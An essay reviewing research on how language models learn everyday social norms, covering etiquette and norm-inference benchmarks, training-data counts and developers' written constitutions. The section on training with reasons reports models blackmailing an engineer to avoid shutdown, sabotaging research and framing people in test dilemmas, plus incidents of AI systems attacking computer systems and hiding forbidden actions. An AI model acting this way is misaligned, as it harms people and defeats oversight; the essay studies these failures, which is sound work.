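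Norms about kissing, flirting and swearing may also be easy to predict from other knowledge about a country. A model that knows how religious a society is could make a good guess about whether people there accept kissing in a park, without having read anything about parks or kissing there. It would still have learned this from text, though not from text about the norm. There is no equally familiar trait from which it could predict where people object to someone reading a newspaper.

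The codification hypothesis could also explain the result. Some countries have public decency laws that cover kissing or swearing, but hardly any regulate reading the newspaper or talking. Nobody has labeled the 150 scenarios by whether such laws cover them.

We can infer little about neighbours from this result. People object to loud drumming mainly because it is inconsiderate, and the share of "inconsiderate" answers was almost unrelated to accuracy (partial correlations between −0.12 and 0.14).

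Models' estimates of how norms have changed also hint that discussion matters. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate norms from twenty years earlier and compared the implied changes with those between an older survey and the new one. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for only 46% to 52% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 65%. GPT-5's and Claude's estimated changes correlated weakly with the real ones (0.24 and 0.23), but these correlations disappeared without the ten scenarios about headphones. People have presumably written a lot about the spread of headphones, although a model could also predict that norms would loosen as headphones became common.

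### Counting text about norms

No published study appears to have counted text about everyday norms and compared the counts with how well models know those norms. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did something similar for politics. They used language models to label whether sampled training documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the stance of the text on a policy is

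(S − O) / (S + O).

For example, 300 supporting and 100 opposing documents give a stance of 0.5. The team then measured the stances of models trained on these texts by asking the models whether they agreed with statements from European voting guides. The models' stances correlated with those of their training data at 0.88 on average.

Each correlation is based on only eight policies. The stances of different pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's stances would probably correlate with a dataset it was never trained on almost as well as with its own. Ceron and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown that the text caused the stances. They also measured which side the text takes rather than how much text there is, so a norm could have a stance of 1 whether ten documents discussed it or ten million.

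Both quantities matter for norms, and neither is easy to measure. Word pairs identify documents about norms less reliably than documents about facts. A document containing "France" and "Paris" is likely to be about the right country and its capital. For a norm about how long a guest may stay, "guest" and "week" appear together in many hotel advertisements, while a story about a cousin who would not go home may contain neither word. Researchers would need a language model to read a large sample of documents, pick out those that judge a behaviour in a situation, such as kissing in a public park, and record the verdict and the country.

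Researchers could then compare an open model's error on each scenario with the number of relevant documents and with whether an enacted rule applies. If error fell as the number of documents rose, and codified norms had no further advantage over tacit ones with equally many documents and similar human consensus, codification would seem to help only by producing more text. To establish the cause, they could train small models with and without some of the documents.

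In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) made a coarser count of cultural text by using a language model to label 5.6 million samples from training data and other collections. One label covers text about social norms and interactions, such as a question about how to approach strangers in the United States. Most of the cultural content in every dataset was factual knowledge and general references to culture, such as foods and holidays. Sahu and colleagues think this helps explain why models do better on cultural trivia than on social dynamics, but they did not compare the number of texts about particular norms with models' accuracy on those norms. The labels are also rough, since in English the model's cultural labels matched those of most human annotators with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.27.

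A count of how often text discusses a norm should also cover the text developers use after pretraining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgments by a larger OLMo model to similar passages in its training data. For answers in English, 96.4% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. But pretraining data are so much larger that they would dominate almost any search of this kind.

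Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of their pretraining sample, compared with 12% of the prompts in an instruction dataset and under 1% of those in a dataset for teaching models to reason. Later training data may also be more one-sided. In the data Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one in pretraining, but by more than six to one in the instruction data. If later training examples about neighbours were similarly one-sided, for instance because nearly all recommended a friendly talk, they could affect a model's advice far more than their number suggests.

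## Stating the norm to the model or leaving it to be inferred

A model may break a norm because it never learned the norm or because it fails to apply what it learned. Researchers can separate the two by putting the norm in the prompt. If the model then gets the case right, it was already able to apply the norm but lacked either the norm itself or the information that it mattered in this case.

### How explicit and implicit norms might work

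Leibo and colleagues suggest why stating a norm should make a difference. Their theory is about people, whom they model as if each had a language model in the brain. In this theory, a person acts by completing a pattern, predicting what someone like her would do next given what she sees and remembers. An explicit norm is a remembered sentence, which affects her only if she recalls it at the right moment. An implicit norm is stored in the connections of her brain's network, like a model's weights, and guides her even if she recalls nothing.

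Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. She will probably eat the apple, unless she remembers that apples are forbidden. If there is a plate instead of the banana, she doesn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because her network already makes eating one extremely unlikely. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one. A new tenant may have to remind herself of the quiet hours, but after a few years she lowers her voice at night without the reminder.

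Leibo and colleagues think that when an implicit norm conflicts with an explicit one, people usually follow the implicit norm. People can talk themselves out of an explicit norm, as when someone feels obliged to donate to a distant charity and then reflects that much richer people give nothing. Argument has hardly any effect on implicit norms, which respond to repetition instead.

If models work in the same way, stating a norm should help most where training has taught them little about it, and should often fail to change their behavior where the norm conflicts with their habits.

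### Etiquette with and without the rule

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NORMAD*, varied how much they told models about a norm. They took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and had GPT-4 Turbo turn them into short stories without place names. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. A model has to judge whether this is acceptable, and it gets one of three kinds of context:

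- **A rule of thumb:** guests should leave a little food on the plate to signify abundance and show appreciation.
- **A value and a country:** appreciation for the host's effort, in Egypt.
- **A country alone:** Egypt.

A model given the rule only has to apply it, while a model given only the country also has to know the norm. Two graduate students who saw the rules judged 95.6% of 480 stories correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 82%.

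Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) audited this test in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, using a corrected set of 2,615 stories and seven models. The table gives the average accuracy and the results for four of the models.

| Model | Rule of thumb | Value and country | Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.928 | 0.715 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.895 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.802 | 0.627 | 0.495 |
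| Ministral 3B | 0.659 | 0.522 | 0.435 |
| Average of seven | 0.784 | 0.612 | 0.546 |

Even a strong model appears to lose more than a quarter of its accuracy when it has to supply the norm itself, though Singh and colleagues argue that much of the drop comes from stories whose correct answer is "neither". In these stories, 30% of the total, the rule has nothing to do with what happens. A model that isn't given the rule cannot determine that it is irrelevant.

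In one story, for example, Maria arrives early at a friend's home, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule is about dressing neatly and not wearing old or dirty clothes, so the expected answer is "neither". GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly when the prompt included the rule. Given only the value of personal presentation and the country, Peru, it answered that Maria's behaviour was acceptable. Given only the country, it answered that her behaviour was not acceptable. Either answer could be sensible, depending on how Peruvians feel about guests who arrive early, but the test counts both as wrong. The story was originally written for Austria, not Peru.

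The published results for each kind of story let us calculate its contribution to the overall drop in accuracy, which is its share of all stories multiplied by the drop in accuracy on that kind.

| Kind of story | Share of stories | Average, with rule | Average, country alone | Contribution to drop | Contribution to Gemini's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 36% | 92% | 86% | 2.1 points | 0.0 points |
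| Unacceptable | 33% | 92% | 66% | 8.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Neither | 30% | 47% | 5% | 12.9 points | 25.6 points |

The "neither" stories account for just over half of the average drop and nearly all of Gemini's. On the other stories, Gemini was right 97% of the time when given the rule and 94% of the time when given only the country. It had evidently learned most of these norms, although they concern etiquette, which laws seldom cover.

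This result looks much better than that of Eriksson and colleagues, who found that models only weakly tracked how ratings differ across 90 societies. The Cultural Atlas is on the open web, so Gemini may have trained on the norms behind the stories. Writers of such guides also choose norms worth pointing out to foreigners. Applying a single set of manners to the whole world would also give many right answers here.

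### Judging whether an action follows a norm

Singh and colleagues also asked the models two separate questions: whether the norm bears on the action, and, in stories where it does, whether the action follows it. They call these applicability and conformity, and scored both with Youden's J,

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

For conformity, J is the share of norm-following actions a model accepts, plus the share of violations it rejects, minus 1. A model that judges every action correctly scores 1. One that guesses scores 0 on average, as does one that accepts everything. When given only the country, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 97.0% of norm-following actions and rejected 59.8% of violations, so its J was 0.568.

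The average J for conformity fell from 0.876 when models were given the rule to 0.534 when they were given only the country. For applicability it fell from 0.629 to 0.045, barely better than guessing. The fall in applicability is little evidence about the models' abilities, because even complete knowledge of Peru wouldn't be enough to identify which rule the researchers had in mind. The fall in conformity is a fairer measure of how much worse models do when they have to supply the norm themselves.

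Models that weren't told the rule mostly erred by accepting violations. In 22 of the stories, someone breaks a Latin American norm about gifts. When told only the country, Gemma 4B accepted all 22 violations and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 19, but Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted only one. Gemini's result shows that the norms could be learned from training data, but most of the models had not learned them or didn't apply them.

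Naming an abstract value helped only a little. On stories with a yes-or-no answer, average accuracy was 76% when models were given the country alone, 82% when a value was added and 92% when they were given the rule. A guest who knows that Egyptians appreciate a host's effort still doesn't know whether to clear his plate, and might even conclude that he should.

The audit doesn't account for all the errors on "neither" stories. An attentive reader who is shown the value could notice that personal presentation has little to do with thanking a host. Rao and colleagues found that people were still over 90% accurate when given a value and a country, though they tested this on only 36 stories. Under the same conditions, the models recognised just 14% of the "neither" stories. This was partly because the original prompt never explains what "neither" means. When Singh and colleagues added a definition,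 models that were shown the rule recognised 80% of these stories, up from 47%, but their accuracy on the remaining stories fell from 92% to 79%.

The small models also made mistakes when the prompt stated the rule. When asked only whether a rule was relevant to a story, Mistral 7B called it irrelevant 55 percentage points more often when the action broke the rule than when the action followed it. It seems to have confused "this rule does not apply" with "this is wrong". Four other small models made the same mistake to varying degrees, while the two frontier models did not. When Gemma 4B had to write a short rationale before answering, its gap shrank from 56 to 15 points.

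The Danish advice study gave models dilemmas in Danish without any house rules or statutes, so they were in a similar position to models given only a country.

### Which mug to pass

Unlike questions about whether something is socially acceptable, most everyday requests don't indicate that manners matter. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) describes someone in a shared kitchen who asks an assistant to pass her a mug. Three are within reach, one clean and two with leftover coffee. She means the clean one if she wants a drink, but probably the dirty ones if she is cleaning up after an event.

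The team wrote 120 such scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant, allowing them to choose more than one. The team kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then generated 9,000 variants of these scenes, which form a test called SNIC. The variants fall into nine equal categories. Seven each cover a single norm, such as serving with clean items or not cleaning things that someone is still using. The other two set priorities between norms, for example that a robot tidying up should deal with hazards before dirty items.

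People often disagreed about the scenes, and many thought that more than one object would do. Depending on the category, between 31% and 65% of answers named only the expected object. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.113 to 0.215, but these values make the disagreement look worse than it was. In the category about serving with clean items, 92% of answers included the expected object, sometimes alongside others. At that rate, two people would agree by chance about 85% of the time on whether to include it, and a kappa of 0.215 would mean they agreed about 88% of the time.

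Abrams and colleagues tested twelve models, mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025. The models saw the scene alone, the scene with a formal description in a programming language, or the scene and description with a list of the norms to follow.

| Model | Scene alone | With formal description | With formal description and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
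| Qwen 2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of twelve | 44.2% | 44.1% | 70.5% |

Abrams and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack a strong knowledge of implicit norms but can follow stated ones. The evidence that they can follow stated norms is convincing, at least for the better models, but the claim about missing knowledge is less convincing, because GPT-4.1 surely knows that people prefer to drink from clean mugs. The list also makes clear that the test is about norms and which consideration should settle an ambiguous request. Without it, a model might reasonably choose the nearest mug or the speaker's own. The participants had no list either, and many of them didn't settle on a single object.

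In the scenes with competing priorities, a model can score highly without agreeing with people. With the list, GPT-4.1 got about 36 of the 9,000 scenes wrong. Even if all those errors fell into one of the two priority categories, it would have got 96% of that category right. But only 37% of people's answers named only the expected object in the scenes about hazards and dirty items, and 31% did in the scenes about tidying a library. The list presumably specified which norm came first, so the model matched the researchers' ranking more closely than people did.

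Among the twelve models, those better at choosing clean tools for cooking tended to be worse at prioritizing hazards over dirty items. Abrams and colleagues suspect that the models are bad at ranking norms. But nine categories give 36 pairs to compare, so a few strong correlations among twelve models could arise by chance.

### Norms learned from other people's reactions

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated places, such as a café and a clothing store, each with a hidden norm that models could not look up. They made the norms arbitrary so that models could not have learned them in training. For example, in one community the queue has to zigzag, and in another people may use only certain doors.

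A model controls a newcomer with an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The model sees where everyone moves, and when someone breaks the norm, a red X marks the offender for one step. After 200 steps, the model's belief about the norm is final. The model then runs new errands and succeeds only if it finishes without breaking the norm.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Four small open models succeeded in between 0% and 3.3%. The errands themselves were easy, since Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate to 90.7%. The difference was largest for queues, where it succeeded 20.8% of the time when it had to work out the norm and 91.7% when it was told.

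People reached 88.0%, but this figure uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that the norms can be learned, not that a typical person learns them.

The models' beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else get a red X, and hardly at all after they watched people comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It then saw 173 such moves go unpunished, but gave up the belief only after it received a red X itself. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or on both that and their own mistakes.

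People learn most everyday norms without explicit correction. In Shasta County, a newcomer could learn a lot by watching two ranchers deal politely with a stray cow, even if he had never lost one himself. A model that ignores what people do without comment would miss most of this evidence.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) made the sanction less informative. A newcomer joined two other agents to discuss exam questions. They shared their reasoning only if its messages followed a hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 norms included using a check mark and replacing "therefore" with the made-up word "plok". The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Given only a record of the last ten discussions, it largely failed to follow the norms, as did a more powerful model in the same set-up.

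Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the community. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, messages followed the norm about 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. Norms that required one small insertion, such as a symbol, were much easier to follow (61%) than those that required an exact number of words or phrases (17%). In some failures, the models may therefore have understood the norm but miscounted.

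In another test, community members also had personal habits that nobody enforced. Editors that followed the norm more often also copied more of these habits. In one community the norm was to include a particular symbol, but the inferred rule also required a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". When Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm less than half as often. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has drawbacks.

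This weakness may not extend to stronger models. Li and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-5.6 Sol, using the eight norms it had followed perfectly and giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm.

### Telling a model that there may be a norm

In one condition of *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) told models that a norm might exist without saying what it was, which would also have been a useful condition for the mugs. Each of their 38 scenarios is a group chat in which the members follow an unusual norm two or three times. In one group, people respond to bad news with a practical next step and no sympathy. In another, they answer yes-or-no questions with a single word. The model then writes the next message.

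With an ordinary prompt, the eight models followed the norm in 33.2% of scenarios on average. When the prompt mentioned that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm, the average rose to 46.1%. About four fifths of the gain came from two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told that there may be a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
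| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

Gemini and Fable 5 could evidently work out most of the norms from a few examples, but usually didn't act on them without the hint. Models may have failed to pass the right mug for a similar reason. The hint helped the other models much less or not at all, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did worse with it. A longer prompt with instructions to find similar earlier messages and imitate the replies brought scores close to 100%, but it spelled out most of what the models had to do.

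The low scores with an ordinary prompt are partly by design, because Winiarek and colleagues kept only scenarios in which Gemini 3 Pro would break the norm without seeing the examples. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, though a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave similar results. They checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand, agreed with 85, and found the judge too strict, as it accepted 29 replies where they accepted 38. With 38 scenarios, small differences between models mean little, but gains of 34 and 47 points are too large to be chance.

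These results partly support the idea that models' habits override a group's norms. Winiarek and colleagues chose norms that go against a chatbot's usual manner, and most models kept to that manner despite the examples they were shown. *SCENE*, the earlier group-chat test by two of the same researchers, found a similar pattern. It pairs opposite norms, and the six models complied 99% of the time in groups that expected informal address but only 64% in groups that expected formal address. They also did better when a group wanted full answers than when it wanted short ones.

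But models sometimes follow a stated norm over their habits. With the rule in the prompt, models rejected 92% of the unacceptable actions in the etiquette stories, including many that are polite in English-speaking countries. GPT-5.6 Sol also followed most of the arbitrary norms once it knew them, though it had no strong habit about zigzag queues to overcome. A harder test would state a norm that conflicts with a model's usual manner, such as a rule against apologising, and check whether the model still follows it at the end of a long conversation.

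This suggests that writing a norm down has a practical advantage largely unrelated to training. A resident of Ryhaven can copy the rule about leaning out of windows into her question, and a competent model will probably apply it, even if the rule was not in its training data. A family with an unspoken custom about who sits where would first have to notice the custom and put it into words, which is difficult for norms that people follow without thinking. The Danish advice study could not have detected this advantage, because its prompts included no rules.

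### Written and unwritten rules in online communities

Online communities would be a good place to compare written rules with customs. Many Reddit forums publish a list of rules, but their members also have unwritten customs. Newcomers may get little help learning either. Wynn and colleagues, who cite research by Chandrasekharan and colleagues on norm violations on Reddit, note that online communities often enforce local norms by removing or ignoring a post without giving a reason.

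Suppose the moderators of two gardening forums remove posts that ask what a plant is without including a photo, but only one forum has a written rule against such posts. Researchers could show a model posts from both forums and ask which ones the moderators removed. They could give the model only the forum's name, or add the forum's rules or examples of earlier removals.

Researchers could also write the second forum's custom as a rule and add it to the prompt. If an enacted rule helps models during training, they should do better on the first forum even when they see only the names. If a rule helps only when it is in the prompt, models should do equally well on both forums until the researchers add the rule, and the written custom should then help as much as the real rule.

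The forums being compared would have to be similar in size and in how consistently moderators remove posts that violate the norm, since nobody can predict arbitrary decisions. Removals also reflect the views of only a few moderators, and ordinary members may be more tolerant. Votes on posts that stayed up would better show what members expect of one another, at least for violations the moderators missed.

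## Which values training on text can capture

Developers write rules for models, much as forums do for their members. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. Even if models track codified norms better than tacit ones, whether developers should therefore write down the values they care about depends on what counts as learning a value.

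### Reporting, applying and acting on a value

A model might learn to report a value, apply it to new cases, or act on it. Suppose a developer wants a model to be honest, and one of its users is a tenant who keeps a cat even though her lease forbids pets.

| What the model has learned | How to test it |
|---|---|
| To report the value | Ask whether its developer wants it to be honest |
| To apply the value | Have the tenant ask whether she may tell the landlord that the cat belongs to a visitor |
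| To act on the value | Let the model answer the tenant's email, tell it to save the lease at all costs, and see whether it lies to the landlord |

A model can pass the first two tests and fail the third. The Danish study tested the models' advice, and the 555 American scenarios tested their predictions of other people's ratings. Neither tested how the models themselves act.

### How values enter training

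Ordinary text is full of values, from complaints about guests to decades of science fiction about AI. Developers then deliberately add values to the model through written principles, preferences between answers, and worked examples.

Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws* how Anthropic uses its constitution in supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

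The scores often come from a preference model, which learns from people's or other models' choices between pairs of answers. A common method gives each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 75% of judges prefer "talk to your neighbour" to "write to the landlord", the scores of the two answers differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The scores don't record why the judges preferred talking. A model trained only to maximise its score would recommend talking every time, rather than three times out of four, which may be one reason models seldom give the minority's verdict.

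Worked examples are conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wishes. Models now write many of these examples, sometimes with the relevant principles in the prompt. A written principle can therefore influence a model through examples that never mention it, so it is hard to tell how much a model learned from the principle itself.

### Training with and without reasons

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this in older Claude models. Nearly all of the earlier training against harmful behaviour had used chats without tools, which had been enough for models that only chatted but not for models that could send emails.

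The team measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates. The team then gave copies of the model different extra training.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
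| A larger set of the dilemmas with reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

So ten thousand examples of good behaviour in very similar situations did not help much. The result was even worse when the team used a preference model to select the examples, probably because that model itself evaluated such situations poorly.

To get answers with more reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues generated them with added instructions, such as to be honest and to work within society's rules and norms, then removed the instructions before training. They conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the reasons, because the instructions may also have changed the answers in other ways, such as making them more open about uncertainty.

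The advice examples were the most efficient, even though the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only commented on it. A model drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. This is the study's best evidence that written principles help, but it only compares rewriting with no rewriting, and rewriting without the constitution might also have helped.

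Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Anthropic had also trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

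### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also had models write documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and trained on these before any chat examples. Training on a large, well-constructed set cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the AI was thinking, including how it set boundaries or dealt with criticism of itself. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning against harmful behaviour.

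The constitution is closest here to a codified norm, while the stories are closer to documented norms, since they show good conduct without citing a rule. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. So text that illustrates a value can add to the benefit of text that discusses the written principle, although the writers of some stories also used the constitution as a guide.

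These experiments tested recall of the constitution, answers to open-ended questions about values, and behaviour in the blackmail scenario. Models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the others, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the models had partly internalised the text and not just memorised it. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have raised all three scores even if remembering the constitution did nothing to prevent blackmail.

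Reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the open-ended answers. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this was still true of Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A model may therefore associate a value with one character and drop it when playing another.

### How far the training carries over

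Stories about good AIs had much less effect in an experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose a good action, and a second copy on the same number of documents in which AIs choose a bad one. A third copy got neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

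On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, the copy trained on good AIs did best and the copy trained on bad AIs did worst. In more realistic chats, these two copies mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. All three had about the same average scores on tasks where they acted as agents. On one benchmark, the copy trained on bad AIs behaved better than the copy trained on good ones. OpenAI suggests that training on text about failures of any kind may make a model more alert to them.

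The amount of text is unlikely to explain why Anthropic's stories worked better, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic used far fewer in its story experiments. A lack of reasons doesn't seem to explain it either, because OpenAI's documents explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. Later training may matter more. Anthropic followed its documents and stories with training against harmful behaviour, which could build on them, while OpenAI deliberately left such training out. OpenAI also did not test documents about its Model Spec.

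Later evidence from Anthropic is mixed too. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it had released since Opus 4.5, so those methods had evidently not solved the problem.

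The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of training on advice carried over to blackmail scenarios, but they warn that a perfect score on their tests would not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey was writing about efforts to shape Claude's character more generally.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. In the study, AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of these failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for being tactful with a neighbour, and people would have to agree on what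 tact is before making one.

### Where written principles conflict or are silent

If written principles steer models, models should behave most alike where the principles are clear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where the principles are unclear. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising his board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

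Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. Disagreement on a request was the standard deviation of these ratings across the twelve models, for whichever value had the larger spread. Disagreement was substantial on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. In the table, doubtful cases count as failures to comply.

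| | All requests (random sample) | Requests that divided the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All five models comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| None complies | 1.1% | 5.1% |

When models give very different answers, at least one should be acceptable under a consistent set of principles. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat cases where every answer violates the principles as a sign that the principles contradict each other or are unclear. This happened for 9.7% of the requests on which the OpenAI models differed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they differed least.

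The study selected requests by disagreement and then looked for faults in the Model Spec. To find out whether faults lead to disagreement, one would rather select faulty cases and see whether models diverge. But the ratio is the same in both directions. If F means that no model complies and D that the models disagree strongly, then

P(F | D) / P(F) = P(D | F) / P(D).

A request that no model complies with is about 4.6 times as likely as an average request to divide the models. The figure is approximate because the team removed near-duplicates in a way that favoured divisive requests.

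It is less certain that these cases reflect faults in the Model Spec. If the five models had failed independently, a 17.9% chance that all comply would imply only a 0.2% chance that none does, so the failures must have a common cause. That cause could be a contradiction in the Model Spec, a habit from training, or a mistake by the judges, who agreed with one another on only about 72% of answers (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42).

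In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 rated an outline of the remaining topics as compliant with the Model Spec, on the grounds that it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it as non-compliant, on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. This is a disagreement over what a rule means, of a kind familiar to lawyers.

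Models sometimes respond alike even where principles conflict. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that these refusals broke the Model Spec's rule about presenting views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. They add that in one of the Spec's examples, the model is supposed to help a tobacco company with a business plan. The models may have shared a habit that was stronger than the written rule, or they may have followed another rule about accuracy.

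The evidence that models diverge where the Model Spec is silent consists mainly of examples. In one, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, and every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer alternatives and others just refused. All of these answers complied with the Model Spec, so it gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones. To show that silence causes divergence, the researchers would also have to count the cases where the Model Spec is silent but the models agree.

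Where the principles allow more than one response, Claude models tend to put more weight on ethical responsibility, Gemini models on emotional depth, and OpenAI models and Grok on efficiency. Zhang and colleagues checked compliance only with OpenAI's document, so the results may not apply to Anthropic's constitution, which has since grown to more than 20,000 words.

### The case for public rules

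Despite such gaps, one can argue that law and other written rules are a good target for training because people can read them and object to them. A tenant at Ryhaven who dislikes the quiet hours can propose different ones to the other residents, whereas nobody can propose an amendment to an unwritten custom such as queueing. If a model instead follows whatever values its developer prefers or its training text reflects, the people affected may not know which value to object to.

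Disagreement about values makes this argument stronger. Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that a society rests on some deep objective that everyone would share after enough reflection. They think people live together despite lasting disagreements because they have ways of settling conflicts. Legislation and courts are among these ways. Leibo and colleagues also argue that trying to align AI with a single set of values may amount to one group imposing its values on others.

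A company's constitution has only some of these advantages. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that Claude's constitution gives final authority to Anthropic's decision-making processes. The businesses that build on Claude rank below Anthropic, and users rank below those businesses. Anyone can read and criticise the document, but users cannot vote on it.

According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Claude's earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one relies more on judgement in the situation. Judgement may suit unforeseen cases better, but it is harder to contest. When a rule forbids something, a user can point to the rule and to what the model did, whereas the user and the company may disagree about whether the model showed good judgement.

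Law as a target for models has the drawbacks seen in Shasta County, where legal rights were a poor guide to how neighbours treated each other, and among the judges who disliked the cap on damages. Much unkind behaviour is also legal. A defender of law can reply that it is only a minimum and that models should learn the rest from custom, which means models must learn more than written rules.

### Why written instructions are incomplete

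Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that even a careful specification depends on unwritten norms. They compare instructions for an AI with a contract. A farmer's seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

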